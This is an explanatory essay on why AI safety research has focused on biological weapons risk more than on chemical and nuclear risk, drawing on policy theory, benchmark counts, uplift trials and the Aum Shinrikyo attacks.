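# Why AI-enabled chemical and nuclear risks drew less attention than biological risk

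## Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and three explanations for unequal attention

Governments usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. In recent years researchers, AI companies and governments have worried that AI systems could help more people make them. Within AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, biological weapons have received far more attention than chemical or nuclear ones. Attention here means effort that anyone can observe: tests, papers, staff, grants, rules and official statements.

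It seems odd that AI-enabled chemical and nuclear risks have drawn less attention than biological risk. One of the earliest alarms was about chemical weapons. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company took a model designed to avoid toxic molecules and made it search for them. Nuclear weapons are the best-known means of mass killing. Yet even tests for chemical risk lag behind tests for biological risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review backed by more than 30 countries. There are three possible explanations. Specialists in biological weapons may have had closer ties to AI developers, the worst biological attack may look worse than the worst chemical one, or biological risk may look like the one outsiders can do something about. Choosing between these explanations first requires knowing how the weapons differ.

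### How the weapons differ

Some biological weapons can do harm that grows after the attack. If a pathogen (an organism or virus that causes disease) passes from person to person, a small release could in principle start an epidemic far from the target. Many of the agents that states have developed as weapons, such as anthrax, do not pass easily between people, but contagious agents drive the worst-case estimates. A chemical weapon harms the people its agent reaches, and the agent then thins out or breaks down. A single nuclear explosion can destroy the centre of a city, and its fallout can drift a long way, but it does not spread from person to person as an infection does. Nuclear harm multiplies through retaliation, since states own thousands of warheads and one use may lead to others. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and discussions of AI mostly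 group them with nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons differ most from chemical and biological weapons in the materials they require. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either has taken states years of work in large industrial plants. Chemical weapons are made from chemicals, many of which are also used in pesticides, plastics or medicines, so governments have to monitor ordinary trade instead of guarding a rare substance. Living biological agents multiply, so quantity is less of an obstacle. Biology does have a commercial control point, because companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders they receive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such screening among the technical safeguards under development.

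Reactors and enrichment plants are also hard to hide, although some states have managed it for years. A chemical weapons plant can look like any other chemical plant. Biological work needs even less space, and vaccine makers and university laboratories use much of the same equipment. AI may make production harder to detect. A working group of scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026) warned that automated laboratories that people can run remotely and with less skill could change the signs inspectors use to recognise chemical weapons activity.

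The fields also differ in how much an outsider can read. The general physics of nuclear weapons has been public since 1945, but governments keep the details of weapon design secret. Biologists publish most of what they learn about pathogens. The classic nerve agents, chemical weapons such as sarin and VX that poison the nervous system, are decades old. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at the University of Cambridge, observes that many toxins are already well known without AI's help. But reading about a weapon does not give someone the ability to make it. Sundaram emphasizes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, and regards the step from the computer to the physical world as a serious bottleneck for anyone trying to make a biological weapon.

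These differences affect people who test AI models as well as people who might misuse them. A biologist can write test questions from published papers, but only people in the cleared parts of government can check a model's answer against a secret weapon design.

Each kind of weapon has its own main treaty. The dates below are the years in which the treaties opened for signature.

| Weapon | Main treaty | Basic bargain | Inspectorate |
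|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | No member may have the weapons | The OPCW in The Hague; members declare relevant chemicals and plants, and inspectors visit |
| Biological | Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (1972) | No member may have the weapons | None |
| Nuclear | Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) | Five states may keep theirs for now; all other members give them up | The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which keeps account of nuclear material and inspects sites |

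The Biological Weapons Convention has never had an inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the talks broke down in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Members have since relied mainly on reporting to one another.

As Sundaram explains, the chemical and biological conventions define what they ban by its purpose, not by a list of agents or technologies, so they ban a weapon designed with AI like any other. Both conventions cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce, so whether attention counts as "chemical" or "biological" is sometimes a matter of labelling. Nuclear inspection tracks material, so the inspectors in Vienna would have the same uranium to account for even if a chatbot could explain bomb design perfectly.

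### Where AI could help, and what uplift means

AI could help a weapon maker find and understand information, design molecules or organisms, plan, and work out why a step has failed. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, mostly help with information, planning and troubleshooting. Specialised tools, which developers train on biological or chemical data, help with design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general-purpose systems can now operate some of these specialised tools, and that developers are adding chat interfaces to others, so users need less training. How much this raises the overall risk is unclear, and there is little research on it.

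AI-aided biological design has advanced quickly. In March 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged, in a study that Sundaram summarises, that current or near-term tools could help design biological molecules, including toxins, but could not modify or create whole pathogens. Less than a year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited a significantly modified virus that a model had generated from scratch. The virus infects bacteria, not people. Such designs also often fail, so someone still has to make and test them in a laboratory.

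Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual way of measuring it. Researchers give two groups the same task, for instance to draw up a fictitious attack plan. One group may use the internet, and the other may use the internet and an AI model. Experts then grade the plans for accuracy, completeness and so on, and the difference between the groups is the estimate:

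uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

Raman and colleagues suggest that society should not tolerate the risk from a model that raises either the quality of a plan or the attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points. If people with only the internet averaged 30 out of 100 and people with the model averaged 55, the model would reach this threshold. Where a test compares users with human experts, they would set the threshold halfway between novice and expert performance, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points. These proposed thresholds leave a margin of safety below the level that Raman and colleagues would call severe.

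How much a model appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. A model that paraphrases textbooks may help a beginner a lot but a trained chemist hardly at all, which is why Raman and colleagues want some tests to use specialist textbooks as the baseline instead of web search. An uplift score also leaves out the size of the harm. Ten points of uplift towards a weapon that could kill a million people may be worse than forty points towards one that could kill a dozen.

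The method can also be applied outside biology. When Meta tested its model Llama 3, participants drew up plans for either a biological or a chemical attack.

### Scale of harm and tractability

Political scientists have long studied why some problems get attention and others of similar importance do not. Much of that research goes back to John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three largely independent streams in government: problems that people think officials should deal with, worked-out policy proposals that specialists refine whether or not anyone is asking for them, and politics, such as elections, lobbying and the public mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams meet during a "policy window", which is often brief. A crisis can open a window, and so can a "policy entrepreneur", Kingdon's term for someone who puts time and resources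 into tying a favoured solution to a current problem.

The scale-of-harm explanation, which belongs with Kingdon's problems, is that people attend to the weapons that could kill the most. If this is right, nuclear and biological weapons should get more attention than chemical weapons, and the order should be much the same at companies, in governments and among funders, because the worst case does not change from one observer to another. But the ranking depends on how people define "worst". The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried both biological and chemical weapons and killed with the chemical ones, so somebody who counts past deaths from terrorism might well put chemical weapons first, while somebody who thinks about pandemics and nuclear war will not.

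Even a real disaster does not automatically draw attention. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Landry Signé, 2026), a review of this literature for the Brookings Institution, cites Thomas Birkland's finding that such events open a policy window only under some conditions. It helps if the public already cares, the cause is clear, and organised groups are ready to take up the issue.

Tractability corresponds to what Kingdon calls policies. A proposal does better if it is technically workable, and later researchers whom Signé discusses add that it should fit prevailing values and not cost too much. If tractability explains attention to AI and weapons, attention should go to risks that people without security clearances can measure and then act on. Biology should get a lot of attention because its literature is open and companies can screen DNA orders. Chemistry should get a fair share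 because its literature is open too. Nuclear weapons should get little attention from outsiders until a government gives them access, after which the work should increase quickly.

A problem with the tractability explanation is that an existing inspectorate could either increase or reduce attention to a risk. The OPCW makes progress on chemical weapons easier by giving people somewhere to take their concerns, but it may also persuade them that the problem is already being handled. If a defender of the explanation can choose whichever effect suits the case, the explanation is compatible with any level of attention.

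Critics have made the same complaint about Kingdon's framework for years. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, of which 334 were attempts to apply it. They agree with an earlier review that researchers use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. In hindsight, almost any outcome can look like a meeting of streams. The best protection is to state in advance which findings would count against each explanation. Heavy effort on chemical risk alongside light effort on biological risk would count against the scale explanation. A large programme in which outsiders tested AI models for nuclear risk without access to secrets would be hard to reconcile with the tractability explanation.

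### Expert communities

Kingdon left room for specialists, as people who refine proposals and wait for a window. Peter Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, gave them a larger part. Haas's subject was the epistemic community, a network of professionals whose expertise in some domain others recognise and whose knowledge bears on policy. Four things hold such a network together:

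- values that give its members a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their domain;
- standards for deciding what counts as good evidence;
- a shared practical project, such as protecting the ozone layer.

The members need not come from one discipline. On this account, uncertainty makes them influential. Officials who do not understand how a problem works can do little with raw data, so they turn to people who can explain the process and what would follow from each choice. Those people then help define the problem and even the state's interests. If they later take posts in ministries and international bodies, their view of the problem can last long after the first consultation.

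The studies that Haas introduced test this by comparison. Each contributor described an expert community and its beliefs, traced what its members did, and then compared policymakers over time, or compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. The cases include whaling, food aid and nuclear arms control. The nuclear case rules out a shortage of experts, the simplest version of the expert-community explanation, because a well-organised body of nuclear weapons specialists had access to governments decades before anyone worried about chatbots. If expert communities account for the neglect of nuclear risk in AI safety, the reason would have to be a shortage of ties between those experts and the people who build AI.

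If this explanation is right, attention should go to the weapon whose specialists advise AI companies, work for them, share funders with AI safety researchers, or attend the same meetings. Attention to nuclear or chemical weapons should grow when someone builds such a link, even if nothing about the weapons or the models has changed. A weapon that drew heavy attention before its specialists had any contact with developers would be evidence against the explanation. Haas also cautioned that experts operate within limits set by power. In one of the collected cases, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, they could agree only on matters that were not politically contested.

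Charli Carpenter has asked nearly the same question about other weapons. Since the early 1990s, campaigners have won bans on several weapons but overlooked at least as many comparable ones. To find out why, *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) compared two weapons that advocacy networks had taken up, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that they had at that time left alone, depleted uranium munitions and autonomous weapons. The neglected pair makes the design valuable, because a study of successful campaigns alone cannot show whether the features they share made the difference, since the failures may have had them too.

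Carpenter concluded that whether an issue gains attention depends largely on what happens inside the best-connected organisations in a network. For weapons, these were mainly the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Smaller groups tend to follow when one of them takes up an issue, and issues that neither takes up tend to stall, whatever their merits.

Carpenter and several colleagues then put the question to focus groups of people who work on human security (the protection of individuals, as distinct from states). *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) reports five sets of factors that participants thought important: the qualities of the person promoting an issue, the qualities of the organisation that might adopt it, the wider political context, the features of the issue itself, and relations within the network. When participants assessed particular candidate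 issues, they raised the last two far more consistently than the rest. The paper adds that relations within the network help to shape how people see an issue's features. The three explanations for unequal attention to AI-enabled weapons are therefore not fully separate. A weapon may strike somebody as especially deadly, or a problem as especially solvable, partly because colleagues they trust think so.

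In April 2013 activists in London launched a campaign against autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", one of Carpenter's examples of a neglected weapon. *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) finds the launch hard to explain by the nature of the issue, because the weapons had no victims yet, the argument was complicated, no government was sponsoring the cause, and two other weapons campaigns were already competing for the same staff and money. Using interviews, web links and campaigners' career histories to study six campaigns, the paper puts more weight on individuals than Carpenter had. A small set of professionals moves between organisations and steers each towards issues that suit their own expertise and ambitions. The timing of a campaign depends less on whether the issue is ripe than on when these people are free to take on something new and on their wish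 to be first.

The two accounts predict different patterns in AI safety. If Carpenter is right, a few leading companies or funders should have settled on biology and others should have copied them. If Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right, attention to biology should have followed particular people, rising at an organisation after a biosecurity specialist joined. Either pattern would support the expert-community explanation.

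Both studies concern campaigners who want governments to ban something. An AI company is a different sort of gatekeeper because it has a product to sell. Signé cites Khanal and others (2025), who call the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some problems over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. A company that chooses which weapons to test its models for has a commercial interest in that choice, which the Red Cross did not have in the case of landmines.

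### The rival explanation: AI may change some weapons more than others

If AI helped more with biological weapons than with chemical or nuclear ones, that would explain most of the difference in attention. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argue that existing models can guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned that AI is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. Sundaram is more reserved, because instructions cannot supply laboratory skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a middle position, reporting that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI gives substantially more help than the internet alone, but that larger studies have yet to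 confirm this.

On this view, equally careful tests for all three kinds of weapon should show the largest uplift for biological weapons. Nuclear uplift should be small in practice, since no model can supply enriched uranium. Chemical uplift is harder to predict, because models can also answer chemistry questions, and the OPCW's advisers concluded that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. Defending this view therefore requires showing that AI helps more with biological weapons than with chemical ones, which takes chemical tests as careful as the biological ones.

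People have run those tests less often. Researchers know most about biological uplift because they have looked for it most, and the limited evidence on chemical uplift could mean either that there is little to find or that few have looked. Dates can help explain the unequal attention where measurements are lacking. If companies and governments prioritized biology before they had evidence that models helped with it, measured uplift cannot be why they started, though it may be a good reason to have continued.

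## How large the difference in attention is

### Public tests

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can score a model, are the easiest form of attention to count. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the most widely used benchmarks for weapons, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge close to dangerous knowledge without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. The original set had no nuclear section. It had 2,225 questions on cyberattacks, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry, or almost four biology questions for every chemistry question.

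Li and colleagues do not explain why they left out radiological and nuclear weapons. Their introduction lists these weapons among the dangers that the US government wanted investigated, but the paper covers only the other three fields. Secrecy may have been the reason, since the team removed every question that experts considered sensitive and took legal advice on US export controls.

The paper is clearer about why biology mattered to its authors. In a questionnaire at the end, on how the work reduces risks to humanity's survival, they name biological and cyber weapons and mention a pandemic that could bring down civilisation, but they do not mention chemical weapons. The paper's biology questions concentrate on agents that could cause such a pandemic. This is direct evidence for the scale-of-harm explanation, but several of them worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so ties to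 experts could explain the same choice.

Li and colleagues also tested "unlearning", a way of removing selected knowledge from a model after training. They applied it to biology and cyberattacks but not to chemistry, because they doubted that the gain in safety would justify the damage to the model's general abilities. One model's score on the biology questions fell from 76% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its chemistry score fell only from 54% to 50%.

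The number of questions alone is a poor measure of attention. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, a chemistry test with more than 30,000 items, about seven times as many as all of WMDP. It tests whether a model handles hazardous chemical knowledge responsibly, a subject much broader than weapons. *EAIRA* (2025), a method for judging AI models as research assistants, includes a chemical risk test designed around the needs of the US Department of Energy. Chemists write safety tests, but AI developers may not use them when they assess weapons risk.

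*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with new models in spring 2025. It lists twelve chemical and biological benchmarks, counting variants of the same test separately. Eleven cover only biology, and the twelfth, WMDP, contains the only chemistry questions. The comparison left out uplift trials and red teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous answers from a model, so it would have missed any chemical work of that kind.

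The gap between biology and chemistry is smaller in some other documents. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes two biological tasks and one chemical task. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has one heading for biological weapons and one for chemical weapons. Neither document has a heading for nuclear weapons.

### Trials with human participants

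Uplift trials cost more than benchmarks, so they are better evidence of what people consider worth testing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven uplift studies with human participants since 2023, including its own. Nine dealt only or mainly with biology, and two covered CBRN weapons generally. None dealt only with chemical or only with nuclear weapons. The list omits Meta's test of Llama 3, in which some participants planned a chemical attack. It also counts biology studies generously, because in one of the nine, three experts only scored a model's answers.

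Biology researchers have found harmless tasks that can stand in for dangerous ones. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten people attempted a three-day procedure for making an insulin precursor, half with only the internet and half with ChatGPT as well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners who had help from several models on biology problems that can be solved at a computer.

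Chemists could run similar trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives synthesizing pharmaceuticals as an example of a harmless stand-in, alongside culturing low-risk bacteria. It also warns that research on AI and weapons could accidentally breach the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention. If the opportunities and legal obstacles are this similar, the difficulty of running trials does not easily explain why biology has nine and chemistry has none of its own.

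Gupta and colleagues' trial at Amazon treated the four kinds of weapon nearly equally. More than 500 people with little relevant training wrote plans for a fictitious attack or, in the nuclear case, a theft. One group used an unreleased AI model, another worked without it, and a third wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it the next day. The graders did not know which plans were made with the model's help. Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if the model improved both new plans and revised ones, by a statistically significant margin and by at least a tenth of the grading scale.

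| Weapon | Participants | Goal of the plan | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 139 | At least 100 serious infections at a public event | 19% | No |
| Chemical | 137 | At least 100 casualties at a public event | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 120 | At least 100 people exposed to dangerous radiation at a public event | 68% | Yes |
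| Nuclear | 135 | Obtain material for one weapon and smuggle it abroad | 26% | No |

Biology showed the least uplift of the four. Amazon then added safeguards against the radiological uplift, and it did not appear in a repeat test. These results count against the idea that biology gets more attention simply because AI helps more with it. But they come from one model and from plans that nobody carried out, and the biological scenario involved a hundred infections, not a pandemic.

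The nuclear part of the trial counts against the tractability explanation because that part needed little secret knowledge. Gupta and colleagues asked about smuggling instead of bomb design and recruited eleven technical experts to grade the plans. One trial is much less than a research programme, but it shows that outsiders could have studied part of the nuclear problem earlier.

The experts' backgrounds may help explain why this trial was so even-handed. Four of its authors came from Nemesys Insights, and one of them, Gary Ackerman, had helped describe a database of CBRN incidents involving non-state groups. The database includes 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent and 89 biological ones, so anyone who started from it would have had little reason to test biology alone. But Amazon's safety policy already named all four kinds of weapon, and the company may have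 decided what the trial would cover before it chose its experts.

Counting people instead of studies makes the gap smaller. The listed biology trials that report a plain number of participants had 328 in total. Adding the 139 from the Amazon trial brings biology to about 470 people, compared with 137 for chemical weapons and 135 for nuclear weapons.

### What joint labels hide

Chemical and biological risk often share a label, which can make chemical risk look better covered than it is. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting benchmark results after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover details such as how many questions a test has, how the developer graded the answers and how well human experts did. The standard applies to both chemical and biological tests, but when Reed and colleagues used it to assess the three model reports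 from 2025, nearly all the material available to assess was about biology.

McCaslin and colleagues start with chemical and biological risks because security and law enforcement specialists have studied the misuse of both, and because there seems to be more agreement than in many other areas about which levels of AI capability are dangerous. They say the standard could easily extend to cybersecurity or to AI that improves itself, but they do not mention nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, early attention can attract more attention, because a standard is easier to set in a field that already has agreed thresholds.

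The wider label "CBRN" can hide even more of the difference in attention. The automated tests in the CBRN section of *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) include a later version of WMDP, with 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, and a test of finding mistakes in biology protocols. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses the same WMDP questions and describes another chemistry test, in which the model must identify chemicals from images of their structure and judge whether to answer. It also uses human uplift studies, so the automated tests are only part of the evaluation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats CBRN as one of six catastrophic risks, but its detailed example is a biological weapon.

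The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a joint section on "biological and chemical risks" and no section on nuclear weapons. All five key points at the start of the joint section mention biology, but only one mentions chemical weapons. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post about the report, refers to the joint section as the section on biological risks.

The section's findings are just as uneven between biology and chemistry. For biology, it cites a model that outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found only 3% had any safeguards. It gives no comparable figures for chemistry, and mostly reports that models can provide information relevant to chemical weapons and that specialised tools can design toxic molecules. It describes the size of the risk as uncertain in both fields.

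The biggest contrast is in the remedies. Besides safeguards inside AI models and the screening of DNA orders, the section discusses watching for outbreaks, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and reducing the spread of disease indoors. It has no similar list for chemical weapons, which could include tighter checks on the sale of ingredients. This fits the tractability explanation, because people worried about biological weapons can find an existing programme of work. Still, an evidence review can only summarise existing research, so the space it gives each weapon partly reflects earlier choices by researchers and funders.

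### Organisations and money

SecureBio made four of the twelve benchmarks that Reed and colleagues list. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, made or co-developed three, and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific worked with OpenAI on two. SecureBio's staff also helped to write WMDP and the STREAM standard. An AI company that wants to test for biological risk can therefore turn to specialists who already know how models work.

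Chemistry has specialists too, but many of them work at the OPCW, in universities and in government laboratories, and have less contact with AI companies. The difference in test suppliers supports the expert-community explanation, but biosecurity groups may have either drawn the companies' attention to biology or grown because the companies were already looking for biology tests.

Funding follows a similar pattern. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has had separate programmes on AI and biosecurity for about a decade. People in both fields could therefore share a funder, and often the same conferences and career advice. Chemical weapons have had no private funder of similar prominence.

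The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a last round of grants. Nuclear organisations were therefore looking for new money at about the time ChatGPT made language models a public concern, and were poorly placed to start work on an unfamiliar technology.

Grant totals are a misleading way to compare attention to AI-enabled weapons, because much biosecurity money pays for work on natural pandemics, and much nuclear money has gone to arms control and securing existing stockpiles. Governments also spend far more on nuclear security than foundations do. The funding history is better evidence of who was in a position to meet AI researchers than of how much anyone spent on AI.

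### Nuclear weapons as a different kind of AI problem

Much of the attention to AI and nuclear weapons, including the debate over AI's place in nuclear command and control, concerns how AI might affect the decisions of states that already have these weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios to test how models answer questions of nuclear policy. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation have 25 each. Even the proliferation scenarios are about policy choices, so a model's score is little evidence of how much it could teach someone who wanted to build a bomb.

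Jensen and colleagues work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at the company Scale AI. Scale AI had also helped create WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge. Specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios for the nuclear benchmark, so it tests the questions their field studies. A count of publications on AI and nuclear weapons would include this benchmark and make nuclear risk look well covered, even though the benchmark is not an uplift trial.

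Public counts exclude tests that governments keep secret. This is a modest problem for biology, because much of the work is public, but the counts could be far too low for nuclear weapons, where much of the expertise is classified.

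## Aum Shinrikyo's attacks and the question of scale

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is a natural test of whether weapons that do more harm get more attention. Over about five years, the same leaders used the same funds to try to obtain biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but only the chemical weapons killed anyone.

### What the sect tried

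Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and came to predict an apocalypse that only its members would survive. In 1990 the sect ran for parliament, spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, this defeat seems to have led Asahara to try to start the apocalypse rather than just survive it. Bleek draws on *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), and had worked on its early stages. For that study, a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, interviewed former leaders of the sect, including some on death row.

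*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1995 report by US Senate staff, estimated that Aum Shinrikyo had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members, with about three times as many members in Russia as in Japan. The sect's leaders recruited scientists and technicians in both countries. How much they spent on weapons is less clear, as Bleek mentions only "millions of dollars" and substantial infrastructure.

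Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research on viruses. Another senior member was a medical doctor. They had real expertise, but not quite in the right field, because both biological agents the sect seriously pursued, anthrax and botulinum toxin, come from bacteria. Masami Tsuchiya, who worked on the chemical programme, had a graduate degree in chemistry.

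In 1990 Aum Shinrikyo members drove around the Tokyo area spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and a rival sect's headquarters. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice. In 1993 they tried to spread anthrax, first from the roof of one of their own buildings and later from a truck. Neighbours complained of the smell, and some birds and pets may have died, but no people are known to have been harmed. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never had a harmful strain of either bacterium, and that other obstacles would probably have stopped it anyway.

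The nuclear effort got no further. The sect bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, and one of its leaders, Kiyohide Hayakawa, went to Russia repeatedly in 1994, reportedly with $15 million to spend on a bomb.

Aum's chemical weapons program began alongside its biological one and became a substitute for it. In June 1994, members released sarin at night in Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the sect. On 20 March 1995, with police raids imminent, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush.

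Sources differ on the toll. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, lists eight dead and about 140 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. Its injury figures come from criminal trials for Matsumoto and from benefit payments for Tokyo. ICSA (2009), an association that studies cults, published a Japanese lawyer's summary of the trials that lists seven dead and about 660 injured in Matsumoto, and 12 dead and about 5,500 injured in Tokyo. In its report on the Danzig study, Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives 20 deaths for the two attacks together. The death counts differ partly because some victims died years later, including an eighth from the Matsumoto attack in 2008 and a fourteenth from the Tokyo attack in 2020. The injury counts also cover a wide range of severity. An early tally for Tokyo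 had just under 3,800 injured, of whom nearly 1,000 were hospitalized.

Followers also attacked three men with VX, another nerve agent. Bleek describes the sect's chemical assassination attempts as failures, but the ministry records that one of the men died.

### Two readings of the case

Danzig concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said at the study's launch, while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. If he is right, people concerned with what a group could actually carry out should consider chemical weapons first.

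Asahara wanted to bring on the end of the world, but the sarin attacks killed about twenty people. The sect had nearly completed a plant for making sarin on a much larger scale. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), an article written soon after the attack, estimated that better sarin, better dispersed, could have caused tens of thousands of casualties in the subway. That is a guess about an attack that did not happen, and "casualties" includes the injured. Even if all of them had died, the toll would have been about a thousandth of the 1918 influenza pandemic's. So the case can also support the view that even a rich group with a trained chemist could not kill as many people with chemical weapons as a contagious disease could.

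People who studied the sect divided their attention in much the same way. Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical programme because it had caused casualties, and Bleek writes that apparently nobody had questioned the leaders in detail about the biological programme before Danzig's team did. Danzig had long urged Washington to do more against bioterrorism, so his team was studying a threat he already feared. This history gives some support to the expert-community explanation as well as to the explanation based on scale.

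The case raised fears in the United States about every kind of unconventional weapon. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how the sect became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers, and remained so even after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. No terrorist attack on the scale they feared followed. The sect's failures had led Asahara to suspect that Americans were exaggerating bioterrorism to lure groups like Aum into wasting their time, though Bleek doubts that the US government had any such plan.

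The Aum case does not show which weapon AI would help with most. The sect made sarin without AI, so a model might have added little to its chemical programme. A model might have partly supplied the knowledge that Endo's team lacked for the biological programme, but much of that knowledge was tacit, and Sundaram doubts that written instructions can replace it. A smaller group might have no chemist, in which case AI could make more difference to a chemical plot.

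### Chemical attacks beside pandemics and nuclear war

States have killed far more people with chemical weapons than Aum did. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with a mixture of chemical agents, killing an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed 1,429 people by the US government's count, although other estimates range from under 300 to over 1,700. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, had counted 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war by early 2019 and attributed about 98% of them to the Syrian government.

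Russian forces have used chemical agents in Ukraine, mainly to drive soldiers out of trenches and into the line of fire. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services called the practice widespread. By then Ukraine had alleged about 9,000 instances, and the Dutch defence minister linked at least three deaths directly to the chemicals. That count excludes soldiers killed by other weapons after the gas forced them into the open.

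When people complain that AI safety neglects the chemical weapons in actual use, they have in mind weapons used mostly by armies with their own chemists and supplies. These armies had little need for a chatbot's help. Even total war between industrial states did not raise chemical deaths to pandemic levels. Both sides used gas for more than three years in the First World War, and it killed about 90,000 people by the usual estimate.

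Pandemics have killed far more people than Aum Shinrikyo's attacks did. A common estimate for the 1918 influenza is 50 million deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths associated with COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 alone. Neither pandemic was an attack, and the deadliest known act of bioterrorism, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, fewer than the sarin attack in Matsumoto. Japan's army killed many more with plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, though historians disagree on how many. The case for ranking biological weapons first therefore rests mainly on natural outbreaks and on the inference that someone could deliberately start a similar or worse one.

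The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO and estimated 34 million deaths in the first few hours. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, modelled the famine that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. They estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to have that effect.

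### Ranking risks by their worst case

One way to compare such different threats is by expected deaths, the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Another is to compare only the chances that each would kill more than a set number of people, such as a million. The two methods can rank the same pair of threats in opposite orders.

| Invented threat | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Chance per year of over a million deaths |
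|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 1 in 5 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 million | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

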